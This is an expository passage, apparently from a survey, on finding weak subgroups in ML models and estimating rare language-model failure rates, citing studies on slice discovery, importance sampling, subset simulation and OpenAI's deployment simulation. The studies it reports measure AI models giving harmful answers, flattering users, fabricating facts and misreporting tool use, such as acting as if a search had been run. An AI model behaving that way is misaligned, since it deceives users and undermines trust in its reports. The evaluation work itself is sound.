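The simplest method is to split the model's results by recorded attributes, such as age, sex or scanner. This can't find a group that nobody recorded. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for such unrecognised groups within a broad label like "fracture".

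One remedy is to add the missing labels. A radiologist sorted 643 hip fractures by location and appearance, and the model under study had detected 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. For the subtle fractures, the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the formula above when a rate is close to 100%, runs from roughly 76% to 96%. The model was almost certainly worse at detecting subtle fractures, but how much worse is unclear.

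Adding labels works only for groups that somebody thinks of. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore also had a radiologist look for patterns in the mistakes of a chest X-ray model. Many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.94 for cases with a drain but 0.77 for untreated cases, where the patient's life may depend on the diagnosis. The overall AUROC of 0.87 mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

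### Slice discovery

A program can do part of this search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped test images by their activations in the model's last layers, then compared a group with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, a difference that a person comparing the two would probably have noticed. On X-rays of limbs, the same method failed to separate groups the researchers already knew about.

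Researchers now call this slice discovery, a slice being a group of examples that share some property. The best-known method comes from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*. It starts by representing each image with a separate model that has learned to match images with text. It then assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden slices *S_j*, and adjusts the slices to make the data as probable as possible:

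$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i|S_j)\,P(y_i|S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i|S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here *zᵢ* is the representation of example *i*, *yᵢ* its correct label and *ŷᵢ* the tested model's prediction. A small γ produces slices of similar-looking images, and a large γ produces slices of images with the same kind of error. Finally, Domino picks the phrase whose representation is closest to what sets the slice apart from the rest of its class.

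To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems in which they knew the weak group, for instance because they had made one subclass rare in the training data. Domino found the group in 36% of them, a real improvement on earlier methods, which found it in at most 23%. But a method that misses nearly two thirds of known weak groups can't show that a model has none. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

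On ordinary photographs, representing images by the activations of the classifier under test gave much worse results than using the image-and-text model. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that this is because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences, such as how a machine took the image, so images that share such a fault may not end up close together.

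The gap was much smaller when the model relied on a spurious correlation, because it then has to represent what it relies on. For these slices, sorting examples by correct and predicted label worked better than Domino's clustering. The marker classifier, for example, misses only ill patients without the marker, so grouping its false negatives yields the slice.

Newer methods do better on the same kind of test. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used 886 public problems from the Domino project and ranked its own method above Domino for all three types of slice tested. But the usual score, precision-at-10, checks only whether the ten most typical members of a proposed slice belong to the true one, so a method could score well while missing most of the group. *GH-ESD* (2025) defends the score because the alternative, recall, depends too much on how proposed slices are matched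 to true ones. *CB-SLICE* (2026) adds a second measure, the overlap between proposed and true slices. According to *HiBug2* (2025), the field still has no standard way to evaluate these methods, so small differences in rank probably don't mean much.

### Tests that change one thing at a time

A developer who suspects a particular failure can write a test for it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that uses three kinds of test to check language software. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing one city's name with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Invariance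 and directional tests need no labels, because they compare a model's outputs with each other. Covering the marker on an X-ray and rerunning the model is an invariance test.

In 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on commercial sentiment models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed at least 98% of tests with sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Those models are long out of date, but the method still applies. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

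Contrast sets change an input slightly so that the correct answer changes too, which makes them nearly the opposite of adversarial examples. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), experts wrote contrast sets for ten language datasets, which took about a week's work per thousand examples. Models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. A stricter measure, contrast consistency, counts a set as correct only if the model gets every version right. Some of the drop in contrast consistency comes simply from requiring several correct answers at once, since a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets three versions right only 73% of the time.

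A recent example shows why the stricter measure is still worth having. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether language models treat missing information as instructed. If a record doesn't mention that a piece of software has approval, the right conclusion is "not approved" when the record is complete and "unknown" when it isn't. Each scenario came in three versions with the same facts but different instructions about completeness, and the stricter measure required a model to get all three right. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all questions correctly, but met the stricter measure in only 77.4% of the scenarios where the instructions changed the answer. A fixed rule scored 90% overall and 0% on the stricter measure. DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak spot was records that were complete for only some kinds of fact, where it correctly treated a missing fact of those kinds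 as false just 62% of the time.

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) also uses pairs, to test driving models in a simulator. Each of its 100 pairs consists of two routes with the same road and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. On the unfamiliar routes, the success rates of seven models fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. SimLingo's, for instance, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the combined score of each of the four best models fell from around 100 to zero. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data completed 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, so nearly all of them were passable.

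Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can reveal a problem but can't prove that a model is sound, because nobody can write every nearby variation. The other tests here have the same limitation.

### Collecting examples that a model gets wrong

Hard cases can also be collected instead of written. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs, in 200 classes, that ResNet-50 got wrong. For dragonflies, 81,413 photographs were downloaded, and 8,925 were left after removing those that ResNet-50 got right. Limiting how often any one confusion could appear, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, and picking clear images by hand reduced the dragonflies to 80.

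The limit on repeated confusions is useful because choosing only the cases with the highest error can fill a test with near-copies of one failure. *Agentic4PDM* (2026), a study of fault diagnosis in machinery, notes this problem and therefore pairs its set of hard cases with a second set chosen for variety.

Selecting test examples by one model's errors also biases comparisons with other models. Suppose models A and B each get 10% of 1,000 images wrong, independently of each other. On the 100 images that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, though the two are equally accurate on the full set. Real models share many errors, which shrinks the gap, but A is still at a disadvantage.

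In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues used each of 18 language models in turn to remove easy questions from four datasets, then tested all 18 on what remained. Nearly every model dropped several places in the ranking when it had done the filtering itself. The exceptions were the weakest models, which already ranked near the bottom. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score 33%.

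Some of that difficulty may come from ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, since stronger filters left more questions on which the human labellers had disagreed. Filtering with several models would spread the unfairness among them but, as Phang and colleagues point out, wouldn't remove the disputed questions.

A test can also be hard because an older system lacked certain abilities. *RAD-LAD* (Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) examined Test14-Hard, a set of difficult driving scenes on which the standard rule-based planner scored 75.2 and human drivers scored 86.0. Adding a few general abilities, mainly changing lanes and replanning the route, raised the planner's score to 80.5. This closed about half the gap with human drivers, because many of the scenes had been hard only for a planner that couldn't change lanes.

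### Rare facts and rare road scenes

For a language model, many of the rare cases are facts. *RPDR* (2026) defines a long-tail question as one whose subject occurs less often than some threshold. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often answer such questions with fluent false statements instead of expressing doubt, so users get no warning. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a finding from the BLOOM family of models that accuracy on rare facts rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (*R²* = 0.98). Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires a model several times larger.

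Answers about rare facts are also hard to grade because sources may disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) collects 1,094 questions from little-read parts of the web and measures how many of the verified accounts a model can recall without looking anything up. A test that accepts only one answer would not measure this.

In driving, rare cases are hard to find at all. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its driving logs with hand-written rules and a language model. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, the search picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, with human ratings of possible paths. Six systems with detailed reports scored between 7.54 and 7.99 out of 10. The systems may differ more than their scores do, because even a path far from every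 rated one gets a 4.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, spent two years recording 1,000 unusual scenarios, including accidents, roadworks and bad weather. Most driving models averaged between 3 and 5 on their scale, scores given for ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. Models that explained their plans first did better overall, but they failed to carry out at least one stated action in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model.

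### Groups that are weak only by chance

Anyone who searches enough groups will find some that look bad by chance. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 40 groups defined by one attribute and 760 defined by two. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 90% in all 800, and each has 50 test cases. About 20 of them will still show an accuracy of 80% or less. A clustering program can form far more groups than this, and it is designed to find those with many errors.

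Developers can rule out most false groups by checking each group on fresh data. The developer searches one part of the data, writes a definition that can be applied to new patients (such as "no chest drain", rather than a list of cases), and measures accuracy on another part. If the 20 false groups were tested on 50 new cases each, on average only about 0.5 of them would again show an accuracy of 80% or less. A group with a true accuracy of 40% would almost certainly do so again. Eyuboglu and colleagues find slices in one set of data and score them in another in their tests. The second measurement is also the better one to report, because the first exaggerates how poorly the model performs on the group.

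### Why a weak group is not a failure rate

Even a confirmed group doesn't tell a hospital how often the model will fail in use. If group *g* makes up a share π_g of patients and the model's error rate in it is *e_g*, then the overall failure rate, for groups that don't overlap, is

$$\sum_g\pi_g\,e_g$$

The searches estimate the error rate *e_g* of each group they find, but not the group's share of patients, π_g. An error rate of 60% means 120 failures per 10,000 patients if the group makes up 2% of them, but only about 2 if it makes up 0.03%. The hospital has to estimate π_g separately, for example by counting the group in a random sample of its own patients.

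Hard test sets don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. The 80 dragonfly photographs in ImageNet-A came from more than 80,000 photographs by a process designed to pick out mistakes, so a model's score on them doesn't measure how often it misclassifies dragonflies. Waymo's 0.03% is closer to a real frequency, but it is the share of driving that met a chosen list of criteria, whether or not a model would have failed there. Groups that no search has found add an unknown amount to the total failure rate. If a failure is so rare that a random sample of ordinary use contains no examples of it, estimating its probability requires methods other than counting.

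## How is a failure too rare to appear in a test measured?

Suppose a developer tests a model on *n* randomly chosen requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

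After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Two thousand such trials rule out rates above about 0.15% at that confidence, but they can't distinguish a failure rate of one in ten thousand from one in a billion.

A popular language model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day at a failure rate of one in a million. Ruling out a higher rate takes about three million trials without a failure. Measuring the rate takes even more trials, because the relative error of a count is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures. An estimate good to 10% therefore needs about 100 failures, or 100 million trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) points out that accuracies of 99.9% and 99.999% look almost the same on a benchmark. Over a million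 requests, the first means 1,000 failures and the second means 10.

Developers mostly count failures even when they are too rare to appear in a test. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini did not show one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 attempts. By the rule of three, which divides three by the number of attempts to get a 95% upper limit, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930.

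### Two kinds of chance

A failure can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because an input causes it only occasionally. Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they have computed, so the same request can get a different answer each time. If *D(x)* is the frequency of request *x* and *r(x)* is the share of answers to it that are failures, the overall failure rate is

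$$P=\sum_x D(x)\,r(x)$$

One model might always fail on one request in a million and never on the others, while another might fail one time in a million on every request. Both have the same *P*. But if a person sends an ordinary request 1,000 times, the second model has about a 0.1% chance of failing at least once, while the first won't fail at all.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured *r(x)* for 313 harmful requests and five open models trained to refuse them. For each request, they first took one answer, generated by always choosing the most likely token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A separate model judged which answers were harmful.

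| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one attempt | In 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would get at least one false alarm in 10,000 attempts. Olmo's figure was only 17.9%, so the judge can't have been that inaccurate on its answers, but some of the other models' figures may include false alarms. The same problem affects every method in this section that relies on an automatic judge. If the true failure rate were one in a million, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce an estimate about a hundred times too high.

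### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling draws cases from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. If *p(x)* is the probability of a case in the original distribution and *q(x)* its probability in the new one, called the proposal, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{x\text{ is a failure}\}\right]$$

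Each failure is weighted by *p/q*. Suppose one request in 100,000 is of an unusual type, and the model fails on a tenth of those, so the failure rate is one in a million. If a developer makes half of a 1,000-request sample the unusual type, the model will fail about 50 times. Each failure has a weight *p/q* of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002/1,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million requests to produce 50 failures.

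The formula is exact for any proposal that can produce every failure, but a limited sample may miss some of them. Suppose the model also fails on a second type of request, which makes up one in a million of the original requests and one in 100,000 of the proposal's. The true failure rate is now two in a million. In 99 samples out of 100, the second type doesn't appear, and the estimate is half the true rate. In the other one, it appears once with a weight of 0.1, and the estimate is about 50 times too high. Averaging the estimates from many samples would give the true rate, but a developer has only one sample.

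*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) set out the problem for language models and provided the test that several later studies use. The models always output the most likely next token, so only the choice of input was random. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently of each other, such as random English words or scraps of code. The task was to estimate how often a model with one, two or four layers would output a particular token whose probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton found the reference values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, while the methods being tested were limited to 65,536.

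Two versions of importance sampling did best. One raised the frequency of input tokens that made the target more likely, treating each position separately, and worked better on the smaller models. The other searched through whole inputs and worked better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. Both have to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

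Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also did at least as well as ordinary sampling at measuring how often two models flattered the user or made things up, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

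However, the main comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers contained no failure, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates. One such estimate, for Phi-4, was five in a trillion. Even where failures did occur, the reference values were rough, since ten failures in 10,000 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also needs white-box access.

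### When the sample misses a kind of failure

Reichherzer and colleagues tested how much measurement suffers when a test contains no failures. They studied fine-tuning meant to make a coding fault rarer, where the developer wants to know the fault's rate before and after. In their first example, the fault was code that compared passwords or similar secrets in a way that could leak information through its running time. Two thousand answers from each model typically contained no faults, so counting them could not show whether the fine-tuning had helped.

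Their method, ALE, uses a family of models with a dial, α. The fine-tuned model is at −1 and the earlier one at 0, and higher settings make the fault more common. The researchers measure the fault rate *P* at a single high setting α\*, estimate the slope *s* of its logarithm there, and extend a straight line back:

$$\ln \hat P(\alpha)=\ln \hat P(\alpha^*)+(\alpha-\alpha^*)\,\hat s$$

The program calculates the slope from the same faulty answers, without a second measurement. For each one, it calculates how fast the answer's log-probability changes with the setting, then averages these rates. In the password example, 124 of 1,024 answers at a setting of 4.5 were faulty, or 12.1%. If the slope were 1.7 (a made-up value), going back 5.5 steps to the fine-tuned model would give a failure rate of 0.121 × e^(−9.35), or about one in 95,000. A 10% error in the slope would change that estimate by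 a factor of about 2.5.

The researchers compared ALE with direct counts for 41 fault rates, some as low as a few in 100,000. ALE came within a factor of three for 37 of them, using 1,024 labelled answers for each batch. On short expressions, where each fault takes a single form, importance sampling was more accurate, with a typical error of 19% compared with 36% for ALE, but it needed about four times as many labels. ALE saved much less computation than labelling, because it also generates many unlabelled answers to choose its setting. It generated about 50,000 answers in total for the short expressions, compared with 56,000 for importance sampling.

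For longer pieces of code, which can go wrong in several ways, the results depended on whether the sample at the high setting contained the same faulty programs as the target model's output. The table shows five of the 12 cases. A ratio of 1 would be a perfect estimate. The reweighted estimates come from the same answers as ALE's.

| Target's faults also found in the sample | Direct count | ALE ÷ direct count | Reweighting ÷ direct count |
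|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 0.72% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, reweighting gave a rate 77 times too low. In the second, a rare fault that appeared once raised the estimate to 11 times the true rate. ALE can extrapolate past missing faults only if the line stays straight, and its estimate was off by a factor of eight in the third row and five in the fourth. An auditor can't fill in the first column without the large direct count these methods are supposed to replace. Reporting both estimates is still useful, since a large gap between them is a warning.

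All of this evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, and short programs. An earlier version of the idea, in Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, fitted the line to measurements at several settings. On the smaller Qwen 3 4B, it needed about a thirtieth as many answers as direct sampling.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate the failure of structures and machines, replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones. It needs a measure of severity, so that one can define a series of events *F₁*, *F₂*, … *F_m*, each more severe than the last and ending with the failure itself:

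$$\Pr(F_m)=\Pr(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}\Pr(F_j\mid F_{j-1})$$

A developer might start with 200 random inputs, keep the 20 with the most severe results and set the first threshold there. The program then makes small random changes to those 20 to produce new inputs. It rejects any change that brings the result below the threshold, and continues until it again has 200 inputs, which now represent the most severe tenth of all inputs. The worst 20 of these set the next threshold. Suppose that after five levels, 60 of the last 200 inputs count as failures. The estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million, from about 1,200 evaluations. Direct sampling would take over 300,000 evaluations on average to find one failure.

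This method doesn't work if a model's results are all equally harmless until it suddenly fails, because there are no intermediate levels of severity to step through. Errors also multiply, so if the estimate at each of the six stages is 20% too high, the final estimate is about three times the true value. Because each new input is a variation of an old one, 200 cases provide less information than 200 independent ones.

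Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built a version called RareTrap that needs only black-box access. Because numbers are easier to change slightly than text, RareTrap draws 200 numbers from a bell curve and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using the internal representations of tokens in a small second model, the surrogate. The prompt doesn't have to make sense. The failures studied were answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that mostly repeated themselves, which are expensive rather than dangerous.

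With the same surrogate, the estimated probability of an overlong answer among the open models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. It was 1.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from 1,900 evaluations, and 0.034% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, from 3,700. The open models always output their most likely tokens, so only the prompts varied. The two commercial models answered with some randomness, so their estimates reflect chance in both the prompts and the answers.

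Eshra and colleagues checked four of their settings against direct sampling, repeating RareTrap five times for each. In all four, the average estimate fell within direct sampling's 95% interval. But the failures in this study were not very rare. In 16 of the 40 tests on open models, the failure was so common that the first 200 prompts were enough to estimate its rate. Even the Sonnet estimate was about one failure per 3,700 ordinary prompts. The researchers claim accuracy only within the range they checked, so nobody yet knows how well RareTrap would measure a rate of one in a million. They also warn that ties, such as two answers of the same length, can bias the estimates.

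The same idea works within a single answer. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the original model but periodically shift computation to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in a failure. This avoids building a separate proposal distribution. The method uses the model's internal representations to identify those answers, so it needs more access to the model than RareTrap does.

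### Projecting from the worst cases seen

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst case will be when the model handles far more requests than anyone can test. Extreme-value theory can help because it describes the largest values in a sample, which often follow a regular pattern even when little else about the distribution is known.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from *r(x)*, the probability that request *x* gets a harmful answer. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *r*), because among the highest scores the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should be close to a straight line:

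$$\ln\Pr(\psi>s)\approx a\,s+b$$

The forecast comes from fitting *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extending the line. On that line, −ln *r* for the worst request shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose one request in 100 has an *r* above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has an *r* above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, and the forecast is that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests.

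| Number of requests | Expected *r* for the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The first two rows are measurements, and the rest are projections. A test of 1,000 requests with one answer each would probably have shown no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous information about 19 substances, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict results for 10,000 or more. They compared their method, which fits a line to the highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

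| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest *r* among all requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests with *r* above a set level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 requests) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest *r* were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have missed by far more. The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time and the bell curve's 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. The third quantity can be large even when no single request is risky. For 500,000 requests with *r* = 10⁻⁶ each, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 39%.

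For most of these tests, *r* was the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to calculate but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error for the highest *r* was only 0.17. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling could supply better values of *r* with a reasonable amount of computation. They used their estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But the set contained 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and was split at random, so most of the requests in the 70% were rewordings of ones already measured.

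The projection also can't reveal a type of request that the test missed. If one request in 100,000 is of a type on which the model nearly always fails, a test of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores then come from other types and don't reflect the model's failures on this one. Jones and colleagues assume that requests in the test and in use come from the same distribution. They note that attackers may change their requests in response to the model, which their study doesn't cover.

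### Scoring estimates of very small numbers

Comparing these methods requires a way to score their errors, and ordinary measures don't work. If the true rate is one in a million, estimates of zero and two in a million have the same squared error, though only the first would lead a developer to expect no failures at all. Wu and Hilton used a score that depends on the ratio of the true rate *p* to the estimate *p̂*:

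$$D(p,\hat p)=\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

This Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling gives zero whenever it finds no failures. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which nobody would have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace it with

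$$B(p,\hat p)=p^{\alpha-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α (unrelated to ALE's dial) sets how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss, and at α = 1.5 errors by the same factor in either direction cost the same. For a true rate of one in a million, and ε = 3.5 × 10⁻¹² in the last column, the losses are:

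| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | New loss with α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Zero | infinite | 1,065 |

The choice of loss changed which method performed best. Parulekar and Liu repeated Wu and Hilton's test with a new method, which applies the stepwise approach to the model's activations instead of its inputs. They compared it mainly with Wu and Hilton's own activation method, which splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This older method assumes the parts are independent, though uncorrelated parts need not be, and it tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. With α = 1.5, the new method performed better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer one. With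 α = 2, the older method performed better because its high estimates avoided the heavy penalty for low ones. A developer worried about missing a disaster might reasonably prefer the older method.

The new method assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and the extreme activations it finds may not correspond to any real text. The reference values are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a relative error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu used the same tiny models and random strings as Wu and Hilton, so their results don't show how either method would perform on a large model with ordinary requests.

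### The inputs behind the number

Every estimate in this section depends on its input distribution, *D*. In RareTrap, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 gave overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts when Eshra and colleagues built them with the model itself as the surrogate, and to 0.93% when they used a different surrogate. Each figure describes a different set of prompts, so neither is the model's true failure rate. The researchers present their results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A fixed surrogate still allows a fair comparison between models, if the buyer cares about that set of prompts.

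The problem also arises with ordinary prompts. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 rewordings. If users chose among those 25 at random, that one rewording would raise the average probability to at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original. A developer who had measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have greatly underestimated the risk.

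Failure rates can also change after they are measured, because a covariate shift can make the requests that cause failures more common. This was one of Wu and Hilton's reasons for studying such small probabilities. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) distinguish estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like. Exploring them helps here, because a developer who knows which requests cause the failures can monitor how common those requests are. A sample of real conversations is the natural choice of *D* for estimating the rate in actual use, but Eshra and colleagues note that tests that replay such conversations lose precision when failures are very rare.

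## Can the failure rate after release be forecast?

Before releasing a language model, a developer has no real conversations with it to sample, but has plenty with the model it will replace. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replayed conversations from the old model with the new one to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

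### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In a method called deployment simulation, the researchers take a random sample of messages that users sent to the old model. For each message, they delete the old model's reply and everything after it, then have the new model write its own reply.

A program searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list, and the researchers add any important ones. They write a grading prompt for each kind and don't change it afterwards. Another language model, the grader, uses these prompts to label every reply. The forecast for each kind of misbehaviour is the share of replies that show it. After the release, the researchers use the same grader and prompts on real conversations with the new model to check how close the forecast was.

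If *Y* is the old model and *X* the new one, the forecast for fault *c* and the rate it is meant to predict are

$$r_c(X\to Y)=\Pr_{h\sim D_Y}\big[X\text{'s reply to }h\text{ has fault }c\big],\qquad r_c(X)=\Pr_{h\sim D_X}\big[X\text{'s reply to }h\text{ has fault }c\big]$$

Here *h* is a conversation up to the user's message, and *D_Y* and *D_X* are the distributions of conversations that people have with each model. The forecast therefore relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one.

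Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business customers, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so their rates apply to only part of the models' use. They tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven cover harmful content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others cover ways of misleading the user.

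### How close the forecasts came

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test uses difficult prompts taken from past conversations in which a model misbehaved. Nine categories had such a test, and over three releases there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model scored zero, so the test gave no direction. Without those three cases, deployment simulation would be right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10.

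The table gives some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two forecasts were excellent, but the last, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast that this would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common. It had first appeared in GPT-5.1, and when the researchers later simulated that release, their automated search found it.

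OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and actual rates across 60 pairs of category and release, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are around a hundred times as common as others in every release. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates, which require no simulation.

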